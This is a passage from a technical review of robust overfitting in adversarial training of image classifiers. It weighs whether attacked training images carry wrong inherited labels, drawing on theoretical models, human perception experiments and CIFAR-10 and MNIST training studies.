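Wrong labels can thus damage robustness, at least when the network fits them and test inputs lie close enough. But Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that robust overfitting can also occur without wrong labels. Its presence on CIFAR-10 is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that adversarial training involves them.

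The first setting is linear regression. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of them, with no random error. The attacker may use only consistent perturbations, which leave the correct answer unchanged. The learner trains only on unperturbed inputs. It has fewer samples than dimensions, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and it chooses the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent does.

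The error in the learned weights has two parts. The parallel error is the shortfall in the direction of the true weights. The orthogonal error is whatever weight the learner gives to directions that have no bearing on the answer. If the squares of these errors are a and b, the ordinary or standard risk (the mean squared error) is a + b. A consistent perturbation can only exploit the irrelevant directions, where it can change the prediction by up to ε√b, and the attacker always pushes in the direction of the existing error. Averaging over inputs, Donhauser and colleagues obtain

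$$\text{robust risk} \;=\; a + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,b + \sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}$$

The table applies the formula at ε = 0.4.

| Learned weights | a (parallel) | b (orthogonal) | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Error mostly parallel | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Exact fit, d = 8N | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| All weights zero | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

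Shifting error from the orthogonal to the parallel direction barely changes the standard risk, from 0.40 to 0.41, but lowers the robust risk from 0.61 to 0.51. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, shifts error in this way. As the penalty grows, the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error rises. With eight times as many dimensions as samples, fitting every correct label exactly gives a robust risk of 1.09, which is worse than always predicting zero, although the exact fit is better when there is no attack.

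The proof shows that exact fitting can harm robustness even when every label is correct. It does not directly explain the phenomenon that Rice and colleagues found, because it does not involve training on adversarial examples. Donhauser and colleagues left adversarial training out of the regression case because unrestricted attacks on a linear regression prevent an exact fit, and consistent attacks would reveal the direction of the true weights.

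Their classification model does use adversarial training. The inputs are again random, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, so it is always correct on clean data. The usual ℓ∞ attack can push an input across the boundary if its first coordinate is close to zero, which makes the inherited label wrong. At ε = 0.1 this happens to about 8% of the training inputs. The consistent version of the attack does not change the first coordinate, so the inherited labels are always correct.

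The two attacks differ only in whether they create wrong labels, so comparing them tests the label-noise account. The resulting classifiers had similar robust errors, and both overfitted. In each case, a classifier with a ridge penalty, which fit the training data less tightly, was more robust than one trained to the limit. Donhauser and colleagues also derived exact formulas for the errors as the sample size and the dimension grow together, which predict the same benefit from the penalty. In this model, then, robust overfitting persists even when all the label noise is removed.

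At larger radii, the wrong labels made the classifier more robust than one trained with consistent perturbations, because they stopped it from fitting its training data. Flipping some labels deliberately had a similar effect, although a well-chosen penalty always did better. This suggests a second explanation for why *NoiLin*, which adds random wrong labels, reduces robust overfitting. The wrong labels may help by making an exact fit harder.

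Donhauser and colleagues conjecture an explanation for the classification result and support it with simulations. To keep every training input at a safe distance from its boundary, the classifier has to use many irrelevant coordinates, and an ℓ∞ attack can move all of them at once. A penalised classifier keeps only the average input at a safe distance and relies on fewer coordinates. If so, the effect should disappear under an ℓ2 attack, which has to divide its budget among the coordinates, and in their simulations it nearly does. However, Rice and colleagues also saw robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 under an ℓ2 attack, so this mechanism cannot be the whole explanation for real networks.

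Donhauser and colleagues also trained a small network on the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST. They first discarded every image that any of three networks needed more than 100 epochs to fit, which should remove most mislabelled and ambiguous digits. Robust accuracy at the end of training was still clearly below its earlier peak.

### Correct labels on weaker evidence

An attack can remove much of the evidence for a label while leaving the label correct. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study attacks that do this efficiently, which they call directed attacks. One example is a small black square that covers part of an animal but leaves it recognisable.

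Clarysse and colleagues analyse a model in which one coordinate carries the class, at +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attack moves only the informative coordinate, and never as far as zero, so the label each perturbed example inherits is still correct. They prove that when there are fewer samples than dimensions, the robust error of a linear classifier rises steadily with the attack radius used in training. In this setting, adversarial training therefore leaves the classifier less robust than ordinary training does.

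Adversarial training can raise robust error because the classifier relies on the informative coordinate in proportion to how strong it looks during training. With r = 12, 1,000 dimensions, 50 samples and an attack of size 4.5, the informative coordinate has a size of 6 in ordinary training. In adversarial training the attack cuts it to 1.5, so the classifier relies more on chance patterns in the other 999 coordinates, which separate the 50 training examples but don't help classify new ones. By the paper's formula, the robust error is roughly 2% after ordinary training and roughly 30% after adversarial training.

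Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in photographs of land and water birds, using motion blur and lighting changes as attacks. They split the robust error into cases where the network was already wrong before the attack and cases where the attack changed its answer. With only 20 training photographs, adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its answer, but it caused so many more mistakes on unaltered photographs that the total robust error rose. Early stopping did not prevent this. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training did harm only with fewer than about 200 training photographs, and with more it improved robustness as usual. On subsets of CIFAR-10 attacked with 2 × 2 black squares, it also hurt with few images and helped with many.

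These experiments concern visible attacks and very small samples, so they do not explain robust overfitting on the full CIFAR-10. However, they are relevant to the lemma Dong and colleagues started from, in which the attacker lowers the true probability of the label as fast as possible. A directed attack is the nearest equivalent when the label is certain. In Clarysse and colleagues' model, it does serious damage even though the total variation distance between the true label distributions before and after the attack is zero.

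### Memorising images that have the right labels

Late in training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls but clean accuracy does not. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask how one network can do both. They assume that every label is correct and that the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, so no attack can move an input from one class to the other.

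A classifier can have no robust error on its training set and be accurate on new images, yet still be easy to fool on the new images. To build one, we can take an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust and change its answers only within distance ε of each training image, where it now gives that image's label. The modified classifier has no robust error on the training set because an attack can't move a training image further than ε. On new images it mostly gives the same answers as the ordinary classifier, so it is accurate but as easy to fool as before.

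Li and Li prove that a network needs only a modest number of additional parameters to reduce its adversarial training loss by memorising the training set, roughly the number of training images times the number of input values per image. For some distributions, a classifier that is robust on new images needs exponentially many parameters. Memorising can therefore take far fewer parameters than learning to be robust.

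Li and Li also study whether training finds this simple solution, by analysing a small convolutional network trained on artificial data. Each input consists of patches, one of which indicates the class while the others contain random noise. The attack can shrink the informative patch almost to nothing. The network first learns the informative patch. Once it has learned enough to classify clean inputs, the attacked patch is too weak to reduce the loss much further, so the network starts fitting the noise patches, which identify individual training examples. Li and Li prove that the trained network has small clean test error and small robust training error, but a robust test error of at least about one half.

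In the simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 98.5% clean test accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. This is weaker support than it seems, because the strength of the informative patch and the attack radius were both 10, so the attack could erase the patch completely. An input without the patch belongs to neither class, so keeping its old label is a clear case of label noise. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring the radius to be slightly smaller than the signal, so a trace of the correct class always remains.

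### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Label noise is not sufficient for high robust error, because on Paleka and Sanyal's sphere a classifier can fit many wrong labels and remain robust. Fitting wrong labels is guaranteed to harm robustness when enough test inputs lie within the attacker's reach, but no proof covers realistic networks trained on a realistic number of photographs. Label noise is also not necessary, since Donhauser et al. and Li and Li obtain robust overfitting with labels that are correct before and after the attack.

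Fitting correct labels closely is not always harmful either. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified version of the transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give each patch of an image. Their data resemble those of Li and Li, with one informative patch, several noise patches and no labelling errors. If the informative patch is strong enough relative to the noise, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero and the network is also robust on new inputs. Their bound on its robust test error is

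$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right)$$

where ‖μ‖ is the strength of the informative patch, SNR its strength relative to the noise, and C a constant. As ε approaches ‖μ‖ the exponent goes to zero and the bound no longer guarantees anything. That is where Li and Li place their attack, with a radius only just below the strength of the signal. The networks and the other assumptions differ as well, but the two results are compatible. With correct labels, the outcome can depend on how much of the evidence for the class survives the attack.

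We would expect early stopping to work on CIFAR-10 under either explanation, because it keeps a network from fitting wrong labels and from memorising the peculiarities of correctly labelled images. Its success therefore does not favour one explanation over the other. The benefit of a ridge penalty in the linear models is similarly ambiguous, because the penalty improves robustness with both noisy and perfect labels.

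## Whether small perturbations change the right answer

Only measurement can show whether attacks on real photographs make their inherited labels wrong. Researchers have measured the distance between classes in standard datasets and asked people what attacked images show. The results depend heavily on the perturbation radius and on which network the attack targeted.

### Distances between classes

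Suppose a cat photograph and a dog photograph differ by at most 2ε in any pixel value. An attacker could then turn both into the same picture, halfway between them, and adversarial training would label that picture sometimes "cat" and sometimes "dog". Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for such pairs. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance (the largest difference in any single pixel value) to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

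| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance between images of different classes is larger than 2ε, except for those involving a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member gives the right answer for every input under every perturbation smaller than r. For example, a cat image perturbed by less than r is still within r of the original and more than r from any dog image. They conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on these datasets, and attribute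 the conflict seen in practice to the training methods.

CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are too far apart for an attacker to make any two of them identical with perturbations of up to 8/255. This weakens the argument that attacks add variance by making the classes overlap.

These results do not show that the inherited labels are correct. In the theorem, an answer is right if it matches the inherited label. The theorem would still hold if an altered cat looked like a dog to everyone, as long as the data contained no such picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured sampled images rather than the whole distribution, and that some dogs may look like cats even though curated datasets rarely include them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that separation only rules out a sample of another class within the radius, so an image may still be closer to an image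 of another class than to any of its own.

The ℓ∞ distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Two CIFAR-10 images can be 0.212 apart even if only one of their 3,072 values differs, by 54 brightness steps. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8 steps each may alter the picture far more.

### What people see after attacks on standard networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on ImageNet photographs. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed perturbations of size 32/255, four times the usual radius for CIFAR-10, to fool ten standard networks at once. As a control, they added the same perturbations flipped upside down, which had almost no effect on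 networks.

Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. In another condition, the photograph showed neither of the two choices, for example an airplane when the choices were cat and dog. People picked the class the attacker was aiming for more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

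Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled the viewers without changing the true class, because people with no time limit generally still saw the original object. They based this mainly on inspecting the images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* by giving 50 people unlimited time to sort cats from dogs at the same radius. Error rates were 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Some of that difference may be because the perturbation hides details people need. These attacks therefore changed the answer in only a small share of cases, even at 32/255.

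Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments at radii from 2/255 to 16/255, with about 390 people in each and no time limit. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, one altered towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. At 2/255, people chose the version altered towards the class named in the question 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the attacks chose it 85.3% of the time. The bias in people's choices grew with the radius, but they made few errors when classifying a single attacked picture, even at 16/255.

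These results support Dong and colleagues on the direction of the effect, since attacks push human judgement towards the attacker's class. The results give little evidence of the effect's size, because people who compare two versions of a picture directly can notice a very slight difference. The extra two points therefore do not mean that the probability of "cat" moved by two points, and nothing here suggests the 10% shift that Dong and colleagues use as an illustration. The effect may be larger for pictures that are already ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already resembled a dog and looked more like one after an attack of only 8/255.

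The wording of the question matters too. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 89% of participants did better than chance at guessing which wrong digit a network had assigned to an adversarially perturbed digit. But in earlier work, people asked to name such digits themselves still gave the original label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks falls to near chance once experimenters control the choice of images and response options. High agreement in experiments like these is therefore poor evidence that an inherited label is wrong.

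### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training the attacker faces a network that is already partly robust, and attacks on such networks affect people much more than attacks on standard networks do. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 30, or about 20/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. Attacks on a standard network hardly affected people's answers. At a length of 30, attacks on an adversarially trained network made people choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attacker aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. In follow-up tests, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds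 made little difference to how often people's answers changed.

Gaziv and colleagues also moved pictures the same distance towards a real picture of the target animal, and this had no effect on people. The distance Yang and colleagues measured, to the nearest real picture of another class, can therefore greatly overstate how far an attacker has to move a picture before people see another class.

The length of 30 was ten times the limit used to train the network, so the 90% is not an estimate of label noise during training. But the comparison is relevant to a gap in the proof by Dong and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker lowers the true probability of the label as fast as possible. Attacks on a robust network come closer to this than attacks on a standard one, which fall far short. If the same happens within a single training run, inherited labels should become less reliable as the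 network becomes more robust, which would fit the late onset of robust overfitting. The experiments did not test this directly.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made the closest measurement at the usual radius in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, the best result at the time. Under attack, it still misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked and clean versions of those images at their own pace. On average, they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions.

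Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

The inherited label no longer fitted about 7% of the attacked test images, and about 3% appeared to show a different class. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would get roughly 10% of the attacked test set wrong. That figure is harder to interpret because it includes mistakes people would make on the clean versions, and because the researchers assume people would make none on the 7,371 images the network got right. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so wrong inherited labels distort the test as well as any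 training that uses them.

The 7% is a rough figure because it is based on three people from the research team and one model. It also comes from strong attacks on test images, while training uses weaker attacks. The only evidence from training attacks is one picture of a horse, which looked like something between a horse and a dog after a ten-step attack.

Later evidence at the same radius is more limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that looked at two images altered within 8/255 and chose, from a short list of classes, the same wrong ones as the attacked model. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people at radii up to 8/255, but they judged only whether an image was perturbed, which people can notice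 without changing their minds about what it shows.

Dong and colleagues warn that the attack distorts every input. In the CIFAR-10 data, most attacked images keep a recognisable class and a small group lose it, so the effect is uneven, as it was for the two Gaussian classes. But four votes per image are too few to detect a slight loss of certainty in the images that stay recognisable. Detecting it would take many independent judgements of each attacked image, like those used to make human soft labels for clean images.

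### Invariance-based examples

Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at images that fooled the network. An alteration can also change what people see without changing the network's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call these altered images invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). The usual test scores the network's answer as correct because it still matches the label inherited from the original image.

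To produce such images, the researchers took 100 MNIST test digits and, for each, searched for the closest training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered each test digit towards its match, within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.3, which is common for adversarial training on MNIST, 21% of the automatic alterations succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of those made by hand succeeded. All the raters agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

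Class separation does not guarantee that a perturbed image's inherited label is still correct. The closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice the perturbation radius of 0.3, yet about a fifth of the digits changed class within that radius.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared the networks' answers with people's new labels. On the digits that had changed class at 0.3, a standard network's answers matched people's labels 33% of the time, and those of a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. They also tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4, measured against the original labels. Its answers matched the original labels for 96% of the automatically altered digits but people's labels for only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time.

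It is less clear how often adversarial training uses images whose correct class has changed, because PGD searches for high loss, whereas Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes of class. But the training objective requires the original image's label everywhere within the radius, so a network that fully satisfies it must misclassify the altered digits, even if it never trained on them.

These wrong labels did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy, since the robust networks still agreed with people on 99% of clean digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is possible because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. The dataset may therefore contain nothing like the altered digits, and a network can rely on features that work only within it. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard to change with a small perturbation, but it is not what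 makes a digit an 8. Wrong inherited labels within the radius therefore do not always cause the loss of clean accuracy they are supposed to explain.

Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations larger than usual can change what people see in photographs. Perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and 16/255 can be enough to make an ImageNet cat look like a printed shower curtain. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues more generally that no classifier that agrees with people can be robust to every small perturbation, because a line drawing adds something people recognise while changing only a small share of an image's pixels.

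### When the label is right for people but not for a standard network

An attacked picture that still shows a cat may contain fine patterns that point to "dog". Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for the case of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any number f(x) computed from the image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

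$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose the first average is 0.3 for a fine texture and 0.6 for the shape of the ears. If an attacker can shift the texture by 0.5 and the shape by 0.1, the averages become −0.2 and 0.5, so the texture now points to the wrong class while the shape still points to the right one. Standard training does not favour the shape for this robustness, because both features help on clean images.

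People go by shape and agree with the inherited label "cat", but a standard network may rely on texture enough for that label to look like an error. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually indicate the same class, so these images don't show which one should determine the label.

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's target class. This worked better on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, the networks reached 87.9% clean accuracy when the targets were random and 64.4% when all images from a class had the same wrong target, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

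Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fine patterns. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two nearly identically, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Standard training on the adjusted images produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a matching result for artificial data with robust and non-robust features. Standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

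However, good accuracy on clean images does not prove that the attacker's labels were right. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result using unaltered images with clearly wrong labels. He trained a CIFAR-10 network for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with the labels it had given them. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

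Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. Even wrong predictions contain information about the model that made them. If a network labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, a new network trained on that label can learn the same association, which often helps it recognise real frogs. In a more extreme test, Wallace used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these clothing pictures and their labels reached 91.04% accuracy on MNIST digits.

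In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that something like distillation occurs, but argue that it supports their view. Their experiments worked across different network designs, so the new networks must have learned features rather than copied the original's parameters. Those features would help on the test set only if they were useful in ordinary images. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that useful non-robust features exist, but it does not show that relabelling can test which label is correct, because networks also learned useful features from Wallace's photographs, whose labels were plainly wrong.

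*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that faint robust features in the attacked images, rather than fine patterns, could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version of the experiment. Such leakage cannot easily explain the results with a fixed wrong class, where the robust features pointed away from the right answer.

Some adversarial examples seem to carry no useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs attacks that fool one network but do not transfer to others. Training a new network on the altered images, labelled with the attacker's target class, teaches it nothing useful. If such an attack makes a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog, the picture contains no real evidence for "dog", coarse or fine, and its original label "cat" conflicts only with that network's mistake.

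## Training runs that test the label-noise account of overfitting

At the usual perturbation radius, people still recognise the original class in most attacked images, so only a small share of inherited labels is plainly wrong. These labels could still cause robust overfitting if the network memorises them late in training. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in training runs. Other groups have proposed causes that do not involve wrong labels, and some of their results conflict with the simplest version of the label-noise account.

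### Overfitting on a fixed set of adversarial examples

Adversarial training alters the images and keeps changing the alterations as the network learns. To separate these two effects, Dong and colleagues altered each image only once. They took 5,000 random training images from CIFAR-10, attacked them with ten-step PGD against an adversarially trained network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on these images for 1,000 epochs with no further attacks. The network overfitted heavily when the attack radius was 16/255, while the same training on unaltered images produced no overfitting.

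The run on unaltered images shows that a small training set and long training are not enough to cause the effect. Training on the frozen images shows that a network can overfit adversarial examples even when the attack does not adapt to the network during training.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether any alteration that makes the images harder to classify would also cause overfitting. They replaced the attack with Gaussian noise with a radius of 80/255, five times as large as the attack's, chosen to make the test error about as high as it was with the attacked images. The network did not overfit, so neither the size of the perturbation nor a high test error explains the first result.

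Dong and colleagues assume that Gaussian noise leaves the true label distribution unchanged, so they attribute the difference between the two runs to label noise. But unlike random noise, an attack also adds patterns that networks associate with a wrong class, even when people would still agree with the label. The comparison with Gaussian noise therefore doesn't show whether the difference comes from wrong labels or from misleading images with correct labels. A better control would use attacks that fool the network but don't change how people label the images. Donhauser and colleagues made the equivalent comparison in a linear model, where overfitting remained. The experiment's radius of 16/255 is also twice the usual one, so wrong labels are probably more common than in most adversarial training.

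### Radius, data quality and very long training

The theorem of Dong and colleagues suggests that label noise grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the data, so they tested whether overfitting does too. In adversarial training on 5,000 images, overfitting was absent at a radius of zero and grew with the radius. To measure data quality, they adversarially trained ten networks and averaged the probability the networks assigned to each training image's label. Overfitting decreased when they trained at a radius of 8/255 on only the images with the highest averages.

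The data-quality result fits the label-noise account, but the selection removes all kinds of hard examples, including correctly labelled ones. Overfitting would therefore also shrink if it came from memorising hard examples with correct labels.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained networks at radii from zero to 20/255 and found that overfitting peaked near 10/255 and then declined. Wei and colleagues' networks showed a similar decline. Between the best checkpoint and the last, they lost 5.3 points of robust accuracy at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Part of this decline is because the networks trained at larger radii had less accuracy to lose. As a share of the best accuracy, the losses were about 11%, 12% and 10%.

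A larger radius should make more labels wrong, so if the number of wrong labels alone determined overfitting, overfitting should keep increasing with the radius rather than peak. Dong and colleagues could reply that wrong labels do harm only if the network fits them, which becomes harder as the radius grows. Yu and colleagues found that variance peaked near the radius at which the network could no longer fit its training images, which supports this reply. But it also means that overfitting depends as much on the network's ability to fit the training set as on the number of wrong labels in it.

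Dong and colleagues also continued adversarial training for much longer than usual. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the robust test error of a large network fell, rose and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. The error of a medium-sized network fell and then rose, while the error of a small one only fell. Two other architectures also showed the second fall, though it came later in the weaker one. The second fall also appeared when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed gradually. It did not appear when the learning rate dropped sharply in stages, perhaps because the final steps were too small for the second fall to happen within 1,000 epochs.

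In ordinary training, researchers had seen epoch-wise double descent mainly when many labels were wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore treat its appearance in adversarial training as a further sign of label noise. The evidence is suggestive at best, because something other than wrong labels could produce the same curve. The result corrects the earlier belief, based on shorter runs, that robust overfitting and double descent are separate phenomena.

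### Training on random labels

For label noise to cause robust overfitting, a network must be able to memorise wrong labels on adversarial examples. This is harder than memorising them on fixed images, because the network must predict the wrong label everywhere within the permitted radius of each image. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind the label-noise theorem, tested an extreme case of this memorisation in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained a large network at a radius of 8/255.

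With the true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES still reached nearly 100%, but PGD training failed to converge. The table shows results for TRADES with and without two common ways of limiting overfitting: random crops and flips of the images, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

| Labels | Crops, flips and weight decay | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
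|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.65% | 37.47% |
| Random | No | 99.55% | 0.15% |
| True | Yes | 97.28% | 49.16% |
| Random | Yes | 69.62% | 0.24% |

The two measures together lowered robust training accuracy by 30 points on random labels but by only about 2 on true labels (last row). This suggests that they do significantly affect the network's ability to memorise, although Dong, Xu and colleagues conclude that such measures do not. Adversarial training normally uses both, so in practice wrong labels are probably harder to fit than the first two rows suggest.

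The same network could fit random labels with TRADES, so PGD training did not fail because the network was too small. Larger networks, a weaker attack, other optimisers and other learning rates did not help. PGD training could fit random labels only when the radius was much smaller, at 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

The paper explains the failure by unstable gradients. Each training step follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, θ. When the images are fixed, a small change in θ changes this gradient only slightly. In PGD training, the same small change can lead the attacker to a quite different altered image, which has a different gradient. Write J for the loss on the attacked image and ℓ for the loss on the original. If K is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the image moves, then for any two parameter settings

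$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla \ell(\theta_1)-\nabla \ell(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

When the two settings are almost identical, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the gradients of J may still differ by as much as 2εK. Successive training steps can then move in different directions and make little progress.

The inequality allows such jumps but does not prove that they happen, so the researchers measured them. When they shifted the parameters slightly in a random direction, the gradient changed abruptly in PGD training and more smoothly in TRADES. TRADES applies the labels to the unaltered images, and its accuracy on those began to rise in the first 25 epochs, before its robust accuracy did. The researchers then gave PGD training a similar order by starting with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifting the weight to attacked ones.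 PGD training then fitted the random labels too. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because changing the suspected cause removed the failure.

They also randomised only some of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, until PGD training failed to converge at 80%. At that rate, correctly and incorrectly labelled images had gradients of almost the same size in PGD training, so the unstable gradients from the wrong labels could outweigh the useful ones. In ordinary training at the same rate, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, and the network could learn from them.

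In the runs that converged, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the noisy labels. When all the labels were original, robust test accuracy also peaked and then fell. Dong, Xu and colleagues infer that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard labels that are too certain for some adversarial examples. As evidence, they point out that robust overfitting disappears at small radii, where hard labels should fit the altered images better. They do not claim that the dataset's own labels are wrong.

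The random-label runs show that networks can memorise wrong labels during adversarial training and that more wrong labels widen the gap, but not that this happens with the original labels. Comparing PGD training with TRADES gives the label-noise account modest support. With the original labels and a smaller network, robust accuracy fell 7.7 points from its peak under PGD training and 2.8 points under TRADES. We would expect a smaller drop under TRADES if inherited labels cause the overfitting, because TRADES does not apply a hard label to the altered image. But the methods also differ in the stability of their gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

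### When the learning rate drops

Robust overfitting often begins just after the training schedule cuts the learning rate, usually to a tenth of its previous value. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of balance between the network and the attacker. In their account, the smaller steps let the network draw a more complicated boundary around individual training images and memorise the fine patterns that the attacker adds to them, which it could not fit with larger steps.

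One test of the label-noise account used attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60. After epoch 150, the network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly if the learning rate stayed at 0.1, but it classified most of them correctly if the rate dropped. Learning to classify these images did not make the network more robust on test images.

Wang and colleagues also explain how memorising these patterns could make a network easier to attack. If an attack adds dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat and the network still learns to answer "cat", it may learn that those patterns indicate a cat. An attacker can then make the network misclassify a photograph of a real dog by strengthening the dog-like patterns already in it, which is easier than adding the patterns of another class.

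If the label-noise account is right, the more often the network mistook attacked training images of cats for dogs before the learning rate dropped, the more its mistakes of dogs for cats on the test set should increase afterwards. Wang and colleagues found such a correlation across pairs of classes. It strengthened after the drop and stayed close to zero in a run where the learning rate did not drop.

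They also checked that the attacked images contain useful patterns from the wrong class. They attacked training images using networks partway through adversarial training, relabelled the images with the classes the networks mistook them for, and continued training on them in the ordinary way. Accuracy on unaltered test images exceeded 55%, compared with about 10% when the new labels were random. Ilyas and colleagues had shown something similar for attacks on a standard network, but this left open whether adversarial training had already removed such patterns. The new result suggests it had not, although these attacks used a radius of 16/255.

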